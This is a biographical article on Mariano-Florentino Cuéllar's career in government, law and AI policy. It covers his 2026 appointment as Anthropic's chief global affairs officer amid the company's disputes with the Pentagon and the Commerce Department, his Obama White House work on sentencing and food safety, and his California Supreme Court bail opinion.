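# Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's career in government, law and AI policy before joining Anthropic

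## The post Anthropic created in August 2026 and the dispute behind it

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, known as Tino, is an American legal scholar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court and a former president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy research institute. On 4 August 2026 the AI company Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy, international engagement and government relations. Anthropic develops the Claude AI models and sells access to businesses, governments and the public. It is a public benefit corporation, meaning its charter commits it to a social purpose alongside profit, and it campaigns publicly for AI safety.

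The company was in open conflict with the Trump administration. It was fighting the Pentagon in two courts, and five weeks earlier the Commerce Department had lifted an order that kept Anthropic's strongest models from foreigners. A company spokesperson told Reuters that Anthropic had chosen a consensus builder with wide experience of government (Dastin, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, 2026). Whether the employer's description is accurate depends on what Cuéllar himself did in each earlier post, not on what the institutions around him did.

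### The job and its neighbors

Anthropic announced that Cuéllar would be in charge of policy, "strategic international engagement" and government relationships worldwide. He reports to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and works from the San Francisco headquarters. His duties include managing relations with the US government and with the many countries where Anthropic is expanding, according to Dastin. This account of the job is Anthropic's own, as the company declined to make Cuéllar available for an interview. To take the job, he left the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that selects members of Anthropic's board and advises the company on its public benefit mission.

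Anthropic already had people doing much of this work. Michael Sellitto, who had earlier directed cybersecurity policy on the National Security Council staff, was head of global affairs by November 2024, when he appeared at a conference listed in the Paris Peace Forum's *Michael Sellitto*. He still held that post in May 2026, when he and other Anthropic executives met South Korea's vice science minister to discuss AI safety and cybersecurity, according to MLex's *Anthropic, South Korea explore cooperation on AI safety, cyber risks* (2026). The Milken Institute's *Michael Sellitto*, a speaker's biography, gives him a different title, head of international policy, for a 2026 summit.

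Anthropic also filled other government-facing jobs in the month it appointed Cuéllar. Teresa Carlson joined as global head of public sector, a role that Pond (2026) placed "at the intersection of government, policy and technology". Later in August, Jeffrey Bleich stepped down as general counsel to become an international special envoy (Legal Business, *Anthropic names new general counsel as current GC steps into policy role*).

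It is less clear how these roles fit together. Anthropic's announcement does not mention any of these people or explain how their work is divided from Cuéllar's. Sellitto's change of title suggests that Cuéllar took over the global affairs portfolio while Sellitto kept the international part of it, but that is an inference from titles alone. Anthropic did confirm that one chief officer, reporting directly to the company's president, is now responsible for both domestic and foreign policy.

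### Two limits on military use

The dispute with the government began as a disagreement over contract terms. The fullest account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin issued the order on 27 August, three weeks after the appointment, and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Neither side contested most of the facts she set out.

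US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which the administration renamed the Department of War in September 2025, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's usage policy for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human control. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this prohibition and no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model.

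In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Starting in December, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft contract language.

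Anthropic had a separate reason for each limit. It argued that current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. On surveillance, Amodei told the Pentagon that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. The company also called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). The difference matters for any settlement because better models could in time remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but not an objection based on rights.

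The Pentagon's case rested on who should decide how the military uses AI. Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered on 9 January 2026 that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a department-wide rule. Officials said they could not let a private company dictate how the military uses its tools in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of the limits.

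That is a serious objection if the company meant it as a standing arrangement, because no commander wants to phone a supplier in the middle of an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the usage policy itself. Amodei denied wanting one, and wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that operational decisions belong to the military.

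### From ultimatum to lawsuit

On 24 February 2026 Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Using that law would imply that Anthropic was indispensable, which is hard to reconcile with designating it a risk.

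Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, which he called a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth then directed the designation in a post and announced that no military contractor could do any commercial business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defense.

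The formal designation was narrower. Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, each citing a different statute. The first statute defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon had never before applied the label to an American company. The letter under that statute excluded Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems. It did not cover everything a contractor might do with Claude, as Amodei stressed the next day when he announced that the company would sue.

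Michael had set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He argued that AI models are acutely vulnerable to manipulation, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained that the company had used the negotiations for publicity and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations.

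The technical part of this argument did badly in court, where the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to the operation in question. On the morning of 4 March, two days after writing the memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

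Distrust remained, and Anthropic had contributed to it. On 4 March the press published an internal post in which Amodei accused the Pentagon and Anthropic's rival OpenAI of lying about their new agreement. Amodei apologized for its tone the next day and said it did not reflect his considered views. Hegseth had signed the designation the day before the leak, so the leak cannot explain it, though government lawyers later cited the post in their defense.

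Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one against each letter. In San Francisco, Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's post and the first designation on 26 March. She wrote in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude, but that the measures appeared designed to punish the company for criticizing the government.

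The other case went worse for Anthropic. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the second designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The three judges accepted that the company would probably suffer irreparable harm, but weighed that against having judges manage how the military obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted by SupplyChainBrain. At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three doubted that a court could second-guess Hegseth. They also suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the vendor might be reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government's position in the summer of 2026 was stronger than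 Lin's orders alone suggest.

### A thaw and a second quarrel

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company released it only to selected organizations. Even as the lawsuits continued, the Treasury and other agencies wanted access. They feared that hackers with similar tools could break into the financial system, and they saw a chance to repair defenses first.

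On 17 April Dario Amodei went to the White House to meet the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* cites sources as saying that both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from Anthropic's dealings with other departments. The White House afterwards called the talks "productive and constructive", and Anthropic used similar words. One unnamed official said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use the company's products. Another complained that Anthropic was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government".

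The Pentagon did not join in. On 30 April Hegseth testified in Congress that "an ideological lunatic" ran Anthropic, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. In the same article Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argued that one agency's failed negotiation had become the policy of the whole administration, and that agencies not involved in it were now looking for exceptions.

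A new conflict began on 12 June, this time with the Commerce Department. The department sent Anthropic an export control directive, a type of order that usually limits sales of sensitive goods abroad. It required the company to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

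The government cited national security. A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with its latest release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The official said the two sides were already discussing how to fix the vulnerabilities.

Those talks succeeded within three weeks. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and access began to return on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had worked closely with the company. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the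 department. In late June, OpenAI had also limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. The June dispute was thus partly about Anthropic and partly about the wider, unsettled question of how much control Washington would take over the release of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time.

Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The truce still held on 4 August, and both lawsuits remained open. Dario Amodei had personally handled the emails with Michael, the February meeting with Hegseth and the April visit to the White House, and some Pentagon officials had come to loathe him. A chief global affairs officer gives the company a second senior figure to send to such meetings. That would be a sensible reason for creating the post,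 though Anthropic has not given it.

### Cuéllar's posts in order

Before taking the job, Cuéllar had worked mostly in public institutions and universities, and several of his posts overlapped. The Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuellar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026) is the source for his years on the court and the length of the Stanford teaching career that preceded them.

- **Late 1990s:** official at the US Treasury Department
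- **Early 2000s to 2014:** law professor at Stanford University, for nearly 15 years
- **2009 to 2010:** special assistant to the president for justice and regulatory policy, in Barack Obama's White House
- **2015 to 2021:** justice of the California Supreme Court
- **2021 to July 2026:** president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- **2024 to 2025:** co-leader of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which advised the state on regulating such systems
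- **January to August 2026:** trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust
- **From August 2026:** chief global affairs officer of Anthropic

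## From the Mexican border to Obama's White House, 1972 to 2014

Cuéllar was born in 1972 in Matamoros, a Mexican city across the Rio Grande from Brownsville, Texas. Both parents were teachers. For many years he and his younger brother walked across the border bridge every day to attend Catholic schools in Brownsville, according to Stanford Law School's *Justice Cuellar*, a profile written early in his time on the California Supreme Court. When he was 14 the family moved to California's Imperial Valley, according to SCOCAL's *Justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar*, and he finished high school in Calexico, another border town. He later became a US citizen.

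He earned a bachelor's degree from Harvard in 1993, a law degree from Yale in 1997 and a doctorate in political science from Stanford in 2000. His first government job overlapped with the doctorate.

### The Treasury and the research that followed

Cuéllar was senior adviser to the Treasury's under secretary for enforcement from 1997 to 1999, by the Daily Journal's dates. The Treasury then ran the Customs Service and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms, so its enforcement office dealt with borders and guns as well as banks. Cuéllar worked on financial crime, border coordination and anti-corruption measures, and the Stanford profile adds firearms regulation. He was in his mid-twenties and advised on decisions that the under secretary made. No published account links him to a particular rule or case.

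The job had a clearer effect on his academic work, inspiring the doctoral thesis that eventually led to an invitation to join the Stanford law faculty in 2001, after a year as clerk to Mary Schroeder, a federal appeals judge. In a 2003 article on money laundering, he argued that the laws disrupted criminal finance less than officials claimed. Prosecutors mostly used them to add punishment for people already caught for an underlying crime, often drug trafficking. The system was much worse at finding financiers who kept their distance from the crime.

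His other main subject was how politicians design security agencies. *Governing Security*, a 2013 book that he presented that March at Ohio State University's Mershon Center (2013), compares the Department of Homeland Security with the Federal Security Agency, which Franklin Roosevelt created in 1939. Roosevelt's agency housed social insurance, public health and education programs. Cuéllar found that grouping these programs under the heading of security gave the president more control over them and helped protect them politically. His account of how presidents gain power by broadening the meaning of "security" is useful background to his later work representing a company the Pentagon had labeled a security risk.

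Cuéllar took sides in party politics. In January 2005, he and a Stanford colleague, Jenny Martinez, published *Why Latinos Should Oppose the Gonzales Nomination*, an essay about Alberto Gonzales, George W. Bush's choice for attorney general. Justia's *Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar* lists the essay among his publications. Cuéllar also had ties to the American Constitution Society, a network of liberal lawyers. After the 2008 election, he co-chaired the immigration policy group of the Obama-Biden transition, which prepared the new administration's plans before it took office.

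### What a special assistant can decide

In early 2009 Cuéllar took leave from Stanford to join the Domestic Policy Council, the White House office that coordinates federal agencies on domestic policy. The White House's *President Obama Announces More Key Administration Posts* (2010) gives his title as special assistant to the president for justice and regulatory policy. Some press coverage of his move to Anthropic in 2026 wrongly used "judicial policy" in place of "justice". Justice policy covers matters such as policing, sentencing and civil rights, while "judicial policy" would suggest choosing judges, which is mainly the White House counsel's job.

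Special assistants are the third rank of White House staff, below assistants and deputy assistants to the president, so Cuéllar ranked below the council's director and deputy director. The United States Government Manual's *Office of Policy Development* (2009) lists the director, Melody Barnes, as an assistant to the president and the deputy director, Heather Higginbottom, as a deputy assistant.

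The post has no legal powers of its own. Congress gives the power to issue regulations, spend money and prosecute to departments and agencies, and a White House aide cannot exercise it for them. An aide in Cuéllar's position calls agencies together when they disagree, turns their positions into options for the director and the president, and tells congressional staff what the president would accept in a bill. Such an aide can have considerable influence, because whoever drafts the options leaves some out, and agencies listen to someone they believe speaks for the president. This influence was controversial in 2009, when critics called many of Obama's coordinators "czars". In *The Debate Over Selected Presidential Assistants and Advisors*, a study for Congress, Hogue (2009) explained that some people used the word to suggest that power was moving into the White House.

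An aide's work leaves few public traces. Senators and cabinet secretaries get the public credit, and the memos stay closed for years. It is therefore hard to say what any one aide achieved, and the main sources on Cuéllar's part are biographies that his later employers published. These agree on the areas he covered but vary considerably in how much they credit him with, and the later ones tend to claim more.

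### The portfolio

When Cuéllar's appointment became known in March 2009, Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, or CISAC, announced that he would direct criminal justice and immigration policy at the council. The job turned out to be wider. By the account of CISAC (2011), he was in charge of six areas at the council:

- crime, including policy on illegal drugs
- immigration and the management of the border
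- civil rights
- health, including the safety of food
- farming and rural life
- regulatory reform, meaning changes to how agencies make rules

The California Supreme Court's *Associate Justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar* later described the job as leading the council's teams for civil and criminal justice, public health and immigration. This meant running the White House's work on those subjects, while the Justice Department, the health department and other departments kept their own staffs and authority.

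Besides sentencing, his criminal justice work included community-based crime prevention and efforts to expand federal support to state and local police. According to a Justia biography from his years on the court, his civil rights work included setting up the president's Equal Pay Task Force.

Immigration was the subject Cuéllar knew best from the transition, and the one on which the administration achieved least. Congress passed no general immigration law in 2009 or 2010. *Stanford Law Professor Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to be appointed by President Barack Obama* (Stanford Law School, 2010) lists his work on border coordination and the integration of immigrants, which agencies could pursue without new legislation. He also represented the council in the first Quadrennial Homeland Security Review, a strategy document that Congress required the Department of Homeland Security to write every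 four years. The council was one White House office among the many agencies the department consulted.

On regulatory reform, the same list includes efforts to make the regulatory process more transparent, but no specific rule or order.

The Food Safety Working Group best shows what coordination involved. Obama announced it in his weekly address of 14 March 2009, and the secretaries of health and agriculture chaired it, according to The White House (2009). The Food and Drug Administration oversaw most American food, while an inspection service in the Agriculture Department handled meat and poultry. The group included both, along with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Environmental Protection Agency and the departments of homeland security, commerce and state, according to its website. It held a public listening day with states, food companies and consumer advocates on 13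 May 2009, and sent the president its general principles on 1 July.

According to CISAC, Cuéllar coordinated this group. Justia's biography makes the stronger claim that he "convened" it, and adds that he coordinated its response to the BP oil spill. The spill began on 20 April 2010, so he can have handled only the first months of the response. The chairs were cabinet secretaries, and the agencies had their own experts. Food Safety News' *Top USDA Advisor Heads to White House* (2010) named Lazarus, an aide to the agriculture secretary, as the department's lead staff member on the group. Cuéllar's job was to keep agencies with overlapping powers moving toward one set of recommendations within about four months. They finished on time, which is modest evidence of his skill at bringing parties to agreement, though agreement was easier because they all answered to the same president.

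### The Fair Sentencing Act of 2010

The sentencing bill is a harder test because it needed Republican votes. It changed the penalties for crack, a smokable form of cocaine made from the powder. A 1986 law had set mandatory minimum sentences, which judges normally may not go below, based on the weight of the drug. Five grams of crack brought at least five years in prison, the same minimum as 500 grams of powder, a ratio of 100 to 1. The thresholds for a ten-year minimum were 50 grams of crack and 5 kilograms of powder. Possessing five grams of crack for personal use also brought five years, although no other drug carried a mandatory minimum for a first offense of simple possession.

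The burden fell mostly on Black defendants. Gotsch (2011) reported in *“After” the War on Drugs* that 79 percent of federal crack defendants in 2010 were African American, while an estimated two-thirds of crack users were white or Hispanic. The US Sentencing Commission, which writes federal sentencing guidelines, had been urging Congress to change the law since the 1990s.

Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill in 2009 to treat crack and powder cocaine alike in sentencing. The administration supported him, and Lanny Breuer, an assistant attorney general, testified for equal treatment, which no administration had endorsed since 1986. Attorney General Eric Holder repeated the position in public, and the U.S. Department of Justice set up a working group to develop proposals to remove the sentencing disparity. In July 2009 the House Judiciary Committee approved its own bill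 for a 1-to-1 ratio, over Republican opposition.

Equal treatment did not have the votes in the Senate committee, however, because members of both parties refused to support it. Durbin spent months negotiating, mainly with the Republicans Jeff Sessions of Alabama, Lindsey Graham of South Carolina and Orrin Hatch of Utah. Early on 11 March 2010 Durbin met Sessions and Hatch in the Senate gym, and at 7:35 a.m. he emailed his aides the terms of an offer. Two hours later the senators shook hands on it at a committee meeting, according to Nevada Appeal's *Senate measure would cut penalties for crack cocaine*.

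Durbin gave up equal treatment and accepted a higher threshold for crack instead. Sessions withdrew amendments that would have limited when judges could reduce a sentence, as The American Prospect reported that day. The bill also greatly increased fines for traffickers and required the Sentencing Commission to add penalties for violence. These provisions gave cautious senators and police groups a reason to support a bill that otherwise reduced punishment.

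The new five-year threshold for crack was 28 grams, about an ounce. The Sentencing Commission had earlier described a mid-level dealer as someone who sells an ounce in a single transaction, so the figure had some basis besides compromise. The powder threshold stayed at 500 grams.

| | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Crack needed for a five-year minimum | 5 grams | 28 grams |
| Crack needed for a ten-year minimum | 50 grams | 280 grams |
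| Powder needed for a five-year minimum | 500 grams | 500 grams |
| Powder needed for a ten-year minimum | 5 kilograms | 5 kilograms |
| Ratio of powder to crack | 100 to 1 | about 18 to 1 |
| Minimum for possessing 5 grams of crack for personal use | 5 years | none |

A dealer caught with 10 grams of crack would no longer face the five-year minimum, but one caught with 30 grams still would. The minimum would still not apply to 30 grams of powder cocaine.

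The Judiciary Committee approved the compromise 19 to 0 on the day of the handshake. On 17 March the full Senate passed it by unanimous consent, which needs no roll call but fails if any senator objects. On 28 July the House took up the Senate's version instead of its own committee's bill. Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who led the opposition in the debate, argued that tough penalties had helped reduce violent crime. James Sensenbrenner, a Republican former chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, called the bill "a very fair compromise". The House passed the bill by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted, and Obama signed it on 3 August.

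Supporters expected the law to help about 3,000 defendants a year, reducing their sentences by an average of 27 months, according to The Nation's *Beyond the Fair Sentencing Act*. It did not help people already in prison. A second law, the First Step Act, made relief possible for them, as Jenner & Block's *Firm Files Amicus Brief On Behalf Of Bipartisan Group Of Senators* explained. President Trump signed that law in December 2018 after months of negotiations between his administration and Congress, according to *The First Step is Actually the Next Step*. Trump thus extended the earlier policy, though Cuéllar held no office in Washington by then.

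### Cuéllar's part in the sentencing law

Two later biographies give Cuéllar a large role in sentencing reform. Justia's says he "negotiated provisions" of the crack sentencing law, and the California Supreme Court's says he led the Domestic Policy Council's efforts to enact sentencing reform. The Stanford profile makes a more limited claim, listing the law as one of his priorities.

Sources from 2010 do not mention Cuéllar in their accounts of the agreement. In a long floor speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Fair Sentencing Act of 2009* (2010), Durbin thanked the committee chairman, Patrick Leahy, and then Sessions, Graham, Hatch and Tom Coburn, a Republican from Oklahoma. *Judiciary Committee Reports Durbin's Fair Sentencing Act* (2010), from Durbin's office, also presented the agreement as a deal between senators. In the House debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Fair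 Sentencing Act of 2010* (2010), the bill's manager, Bobby Scott of Virginia, said Democrats and Republicans on the Senate committee had negotiated and drafted it. The only direct White House intervention reported in the press at the time was a phone call from Obama to a reluctant Republican senator, which a Senate aide described to the Nevada Appeal's reporter.

The omission of sentencing from Stanford's release of 9 July 2010 is more telling, because the release announced a new appointment for Cuéllar just after his return and was meant to present his record well. It credited him with negotiating key provisions of a tobacco law. One innocent explanation is that Stanford did not want to advertise a sentencing bill that had yet to pass the House. A biography on Big Think, written while he was co-director of CISAC, does list federal sentencing among the subjects he worked on.

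Senators rarely thank third-tier White House aides, so Cuéllar's absence from the speeches proves little. He ran the council's criminal justice work throughout the negotiations, and the president had campaigned on this issue, so he very likely dealt with Senate staff and the Justice Department about it. He probably worked on the bill and may well have negotiated parts of its text, though nobody has identified which parts. Durbin made the concession that allowed the law to pass, accepting a 28-gram threshold instead of equal treatment. The law is good evidence that Cuéllar worked within a bipartisan process, though not that he built the consensus himself.

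### Tobacco, food safety and Don't Ask, Don't Tell

The evidence for Cuéllar's role is strongest for the tobacco law. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which Obama signed in June 2009, gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes and other tobacco products. Stanford's statement that Cuéllar negotiated "key provisions" dates from only a year later, when the other participants were still in their jobs and could have contradicted it. But Stanford was his employer, and neither it nor the later biographies identify the provisions or the people he negotiated with. He joined the White House only a few months before the signing, so he must have contributed late, after members of Congress had pursued the bill for years.

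The working group's food safety recommendations depended partly on Congress. The main bill, the Food Safety Modernization Act, would let the Food and Drug Administration order recalls and would require companies to prevent contamination. Durbin was its lead sponsor in the Senate, and Food Safety News credited Lazarus, a former Durbin aide, with helping to write it. By July 2010 the bill had been stuck in the Senate for months. Obama signed it in January 2011, half a year after Cuéllar left. Cuéllar can claim to have helped prepare the policy and, if Justia's biography is right, to have negotiated some of the text, but others finished the work.

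The repeal of Don't Ask, Don't Tell, the 1993 policy that barred openly gay people from military service, shows the limits of the job most clearly. Obama promised in his January 2010 State of the Union address to work for repeal that year. The Advocate's *White House Sends Mixed Messages* (2010) reports that within days White House officials told gay rights advocates the president would not include repeal in his proposals for the annual defense bill, and describes an administration divided over whether to act in 2010 at all. An aide cannot settle such a disagreement, because the decision belongs to the president and his closest advisers.

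In October, with repeal still pending in the Senate, The Advocate (2010) reported that Valerie Jarrett, a senior adviser to Obama, and Jim Messina, the deputy chief of staff, were expected at a White House meeting on how to get it through Congress. Outside groups had done much of the drafting. WilmerHale's *Firm Client Plays Critical Role in Successful Repeal* describes how the law firm helped the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, for 18 months, including with the legislative language. The firm was promoting its own client, so its account needs the same caution as a university's praise of its professor. Congress passed the repeal in December 2010. The California Supreme Court's biography credits Cuéllar with leading the council's efforts on repeal, while Justia's says he worked on it. Justia's wording better fits the press coverage of the time.

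Cuéllar had left the White House by the first days of July 2010, after less than a year and a half. CISAC dated his departure to that month. On 8 July the White House was already describing his job there in the past tense, and on 9 July Stanford described him in a release as "recently returned". According to Big Think's biography, he stayed "through the summer", which is too late.

| Law | Position when Cuéllar left | Signed |
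|---|---|---|
| Tobacco control | In force for a year | June 2009 |
| Crack sentencing | Through the Senate, waiting for the House | August 2010 |
| Repeal of Don't Ask, Don't Tell | Through the House, waiting for the Senate | December 2010 |
| Food safety | House version passed, Senate bill stalled | January 2011 |

Only one of the four laws was complete when Cuéllar left the White House. He had worked on the others too, and the decisive bargain on sentencing took place while he was still there, but "enacted" describes the administration's role better than his. Cuéllar recalled the White House years as a chance to see how people who "disagree profoundly, can find common ground". That description of the sentencing talks is accurate but modest, because it presents him as watching and learning as well as bargaining.

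### Advisory bodies and Stanford, 2010 to 2014

Cuéllar went back to teaching administrative law, which governs how government agencies make rules and decisions and how courts review them. Obama also named him to the council of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small agency that can only recommend improvements in federal procedure. Congress had revived it after some 14 years without activity, with support from Supreme Court Justices Antonin Scalia and Stephen Breyer, who often disagreed. The council's members included Theodore Olson, who had been George W. Bush's solicitor general, and Ronald Cass, who had led the administrative law group of the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. The conference's subjects are technical enough that party loyalty seldom decides them. Cuéllar said he was interested in openness in agencies, better handling of individual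 cases and the procedures agencies use to protect the public in emergencies, according to The Stanford Daily's *Law professor to be appointed by Obama to ACUS*. He stayed on the council until 2015, according to the American Academy in Berlin.

In these years he was also affiliated with the Constitution Project, a bipartisan legal policy group that looked for positions on constitutional questions that both parties could support.

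The Equity and Excellence Commission was a better test of Cuéllar's ability to get people to agree. Education Secretary Arne Duncan appointed him in 2011 to study how school funding affects children's opportunities, and he co-chaired the commission with Christopher Edley, dean of Berkeley's law school. The 27 members included Randi Weingarten, head of the American Federation of Teachers, and Eric Hanushek, an economist known for doubting that more money alone improves schools. People with those views usually oppose each other in court and in legislative hearings, but in February 2013 the commission issued a unanimous report, *For Each and Every Child*. It called for fairer school funding, better teaching, wider access to preschool, help for poor students and stronger accountability.

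Cuéllar was one of the two chairs here, so some of the credit for the agreement is plainly his. The agreement was also easier to reach than the sentencing deal. The report did not commit anyone to spending money, and members could support its general aims while disagreeing about amounts. Durbin and Sessions had to agree on a number of grams that would determine how long people stayed in prison.

On 1 September 2011 Cuéllar became co-director of Stanford's CISAC alongside Siegfried Hecker, a research professor of management science and engineering. Cuéllar succeeded Scott Sagan, a political scientist who had led the center since 1998. The center brings scientists and social scientists together on subjects such as nuclear weapons, and Cuéllar's interests in public health, migration and the design of agencies broadened its leadership's range.

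In July 2013 he took over the center's parent organization, the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. He supervised 12 research centers and programs, including Stanford's center at Peking University. Stanford Health Policy's *Migration and Citizenship (Society)* quotes his view that the institute would need new initiatives "cutting across existing programs". He started university-wide efforts on global poverty and cybersecurity, expanded research on nuclear security and added faculty, according to the California Supreme Court's biography. The cybersecurity work gave him an institutional role in technology policy some years before his main research on AI.

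Stanford Magazine introduced him to alumni at this time as a man with "a seemingly innate ability to bridge divides". The magazine had reason to be kind because of its ties to the university, but it published the description more than a decade before Anthropic had reason to describe him in similar terms. Running the institute also required informal agreement, since professors with tenure and separate funding can ignore a director they dislike. He had been director for about a year when Governor Jerry Brown nominated him to the California Supreme Court in the summer of 2014.

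## Justice of the California Supreme Court, 2015 to 2021

Brown announced on 22 July 2014 that he was nominating Cuéllar to succeed Marvin Baxter, a conservative justice who was retiring after 24 years on the court. Cuéllar had never been a judge, but California law requires only ten years as a member of the state bar. Brown often looked outside the lower courts for justices. He picked Goodwin Liu, a law professor at Berkeley, in 2011 and Leondra Kruger, a lawyer at the US Justice Department, in November 2014, and neither had been a judge. The court had not had a Latino member since Carlos Moreno retired in 2011, and Latino lawyers' groups had pressed Brown to appoint one.

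A State Bar commission evaluated Cuéllar and gave him its highest rating, "exceptionally well qualified". In California, a three-member panel rather than the legislature confirms Supreme Court candidates after a public hearing. In August 2014 the panel, made up of Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye, Attorney General Kamala Harris and Joan Dempsey Klein, a senior appeals judge, confirmed him unanimously. The vote is weak evidence of his appeal to both parties, because the panel looks at qualifications and almost never rejects anyone. In November about two-thirds of voters approved him in a yes-or-no vote, and he took his seat in January 2015.

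The court's seven justices have the final say on what California's constitution and statutes mean. The US Supreme Court can overrule them only on federal law. The justices choose most of their cases from the state's appeals courts, often because two of those courts disagree, and they must also review every death sentence. When a justice steps aside or a seat is empty, the chief justice assigns an appeals judge to sit in.

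With Liu, Kruger and Cuéllar on the court, some observers expected a liberal majority. David Aram Kaiser, a former staff attorney at the court, recalls those predictions in *Opinion Analysis*, a SCOCAblog article on a 2018 case, and explains why the case did not support them.

### Bail that a defendant can pay

Cuéllar's best-known opinion is *In re Humphrey* (2021), on money bail. In 2017 Kenneth Humphrey, aged 66, followed a 79-year-old resident of his San Francisco building into the man's apartment and threatened to put a pillowcase over his head. The victim said Humphrey took $7 and a bottle of cologne. Humphrey had earlier robbery convictions, the latest from 1992. The trial judge never asked what Humphrey could afford, and set bail at $600,000, the amount in the local schedule, then reduced it to $350,000 on condition that he enter a residential drug treatment program. Humphrey could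 not pay, so he stayed in jail and could not enter the program.

All seven justices agreed that a state may not hold someone before trial solely because that person cannot pay bail. Cuéllar relied mainly on *Bearden v. Georgia*, a 1983 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that a state may not imprison a man on probation just because he is too poor to pay a fine. The state must first find that he could have paid and refused, or that no other penalty would be adequate. Cuéllar reasoned that an arrestee has at least as strong a claim, since he has not been convicted and bail is not meant to punish. A judge who does not ask what an arrestee can afford cannot know whether the bail amount is in effect an order to keep him in jail.

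The opinion then set out how judges should decide:

1. Weigh the safety of the public and the victim, the seriousness of the charge, the arrestee's record and the chance that the person will come to court.
2. Consider whether conditions that cost no money, such as electronic monitoring or drug treatment, would be enough.
3. If money bail is still necessary, find out what the arrestee can pay and set an amount the person can reasonably afford, unless there are valid grounds for detention.
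4. Order detention only on clear and convincing evidence that nothing less would protect people or bring the arrestee to court, and put the reasons on the record.

Cuéllar supported the legal argument with figures on how bail worked in practice. The median bail in California was $50,000, more than five times the median in the rest of the country. Six counties had spent $37.5 million over two years jailing people whom prosecutors never charged or whose charges they dropped.

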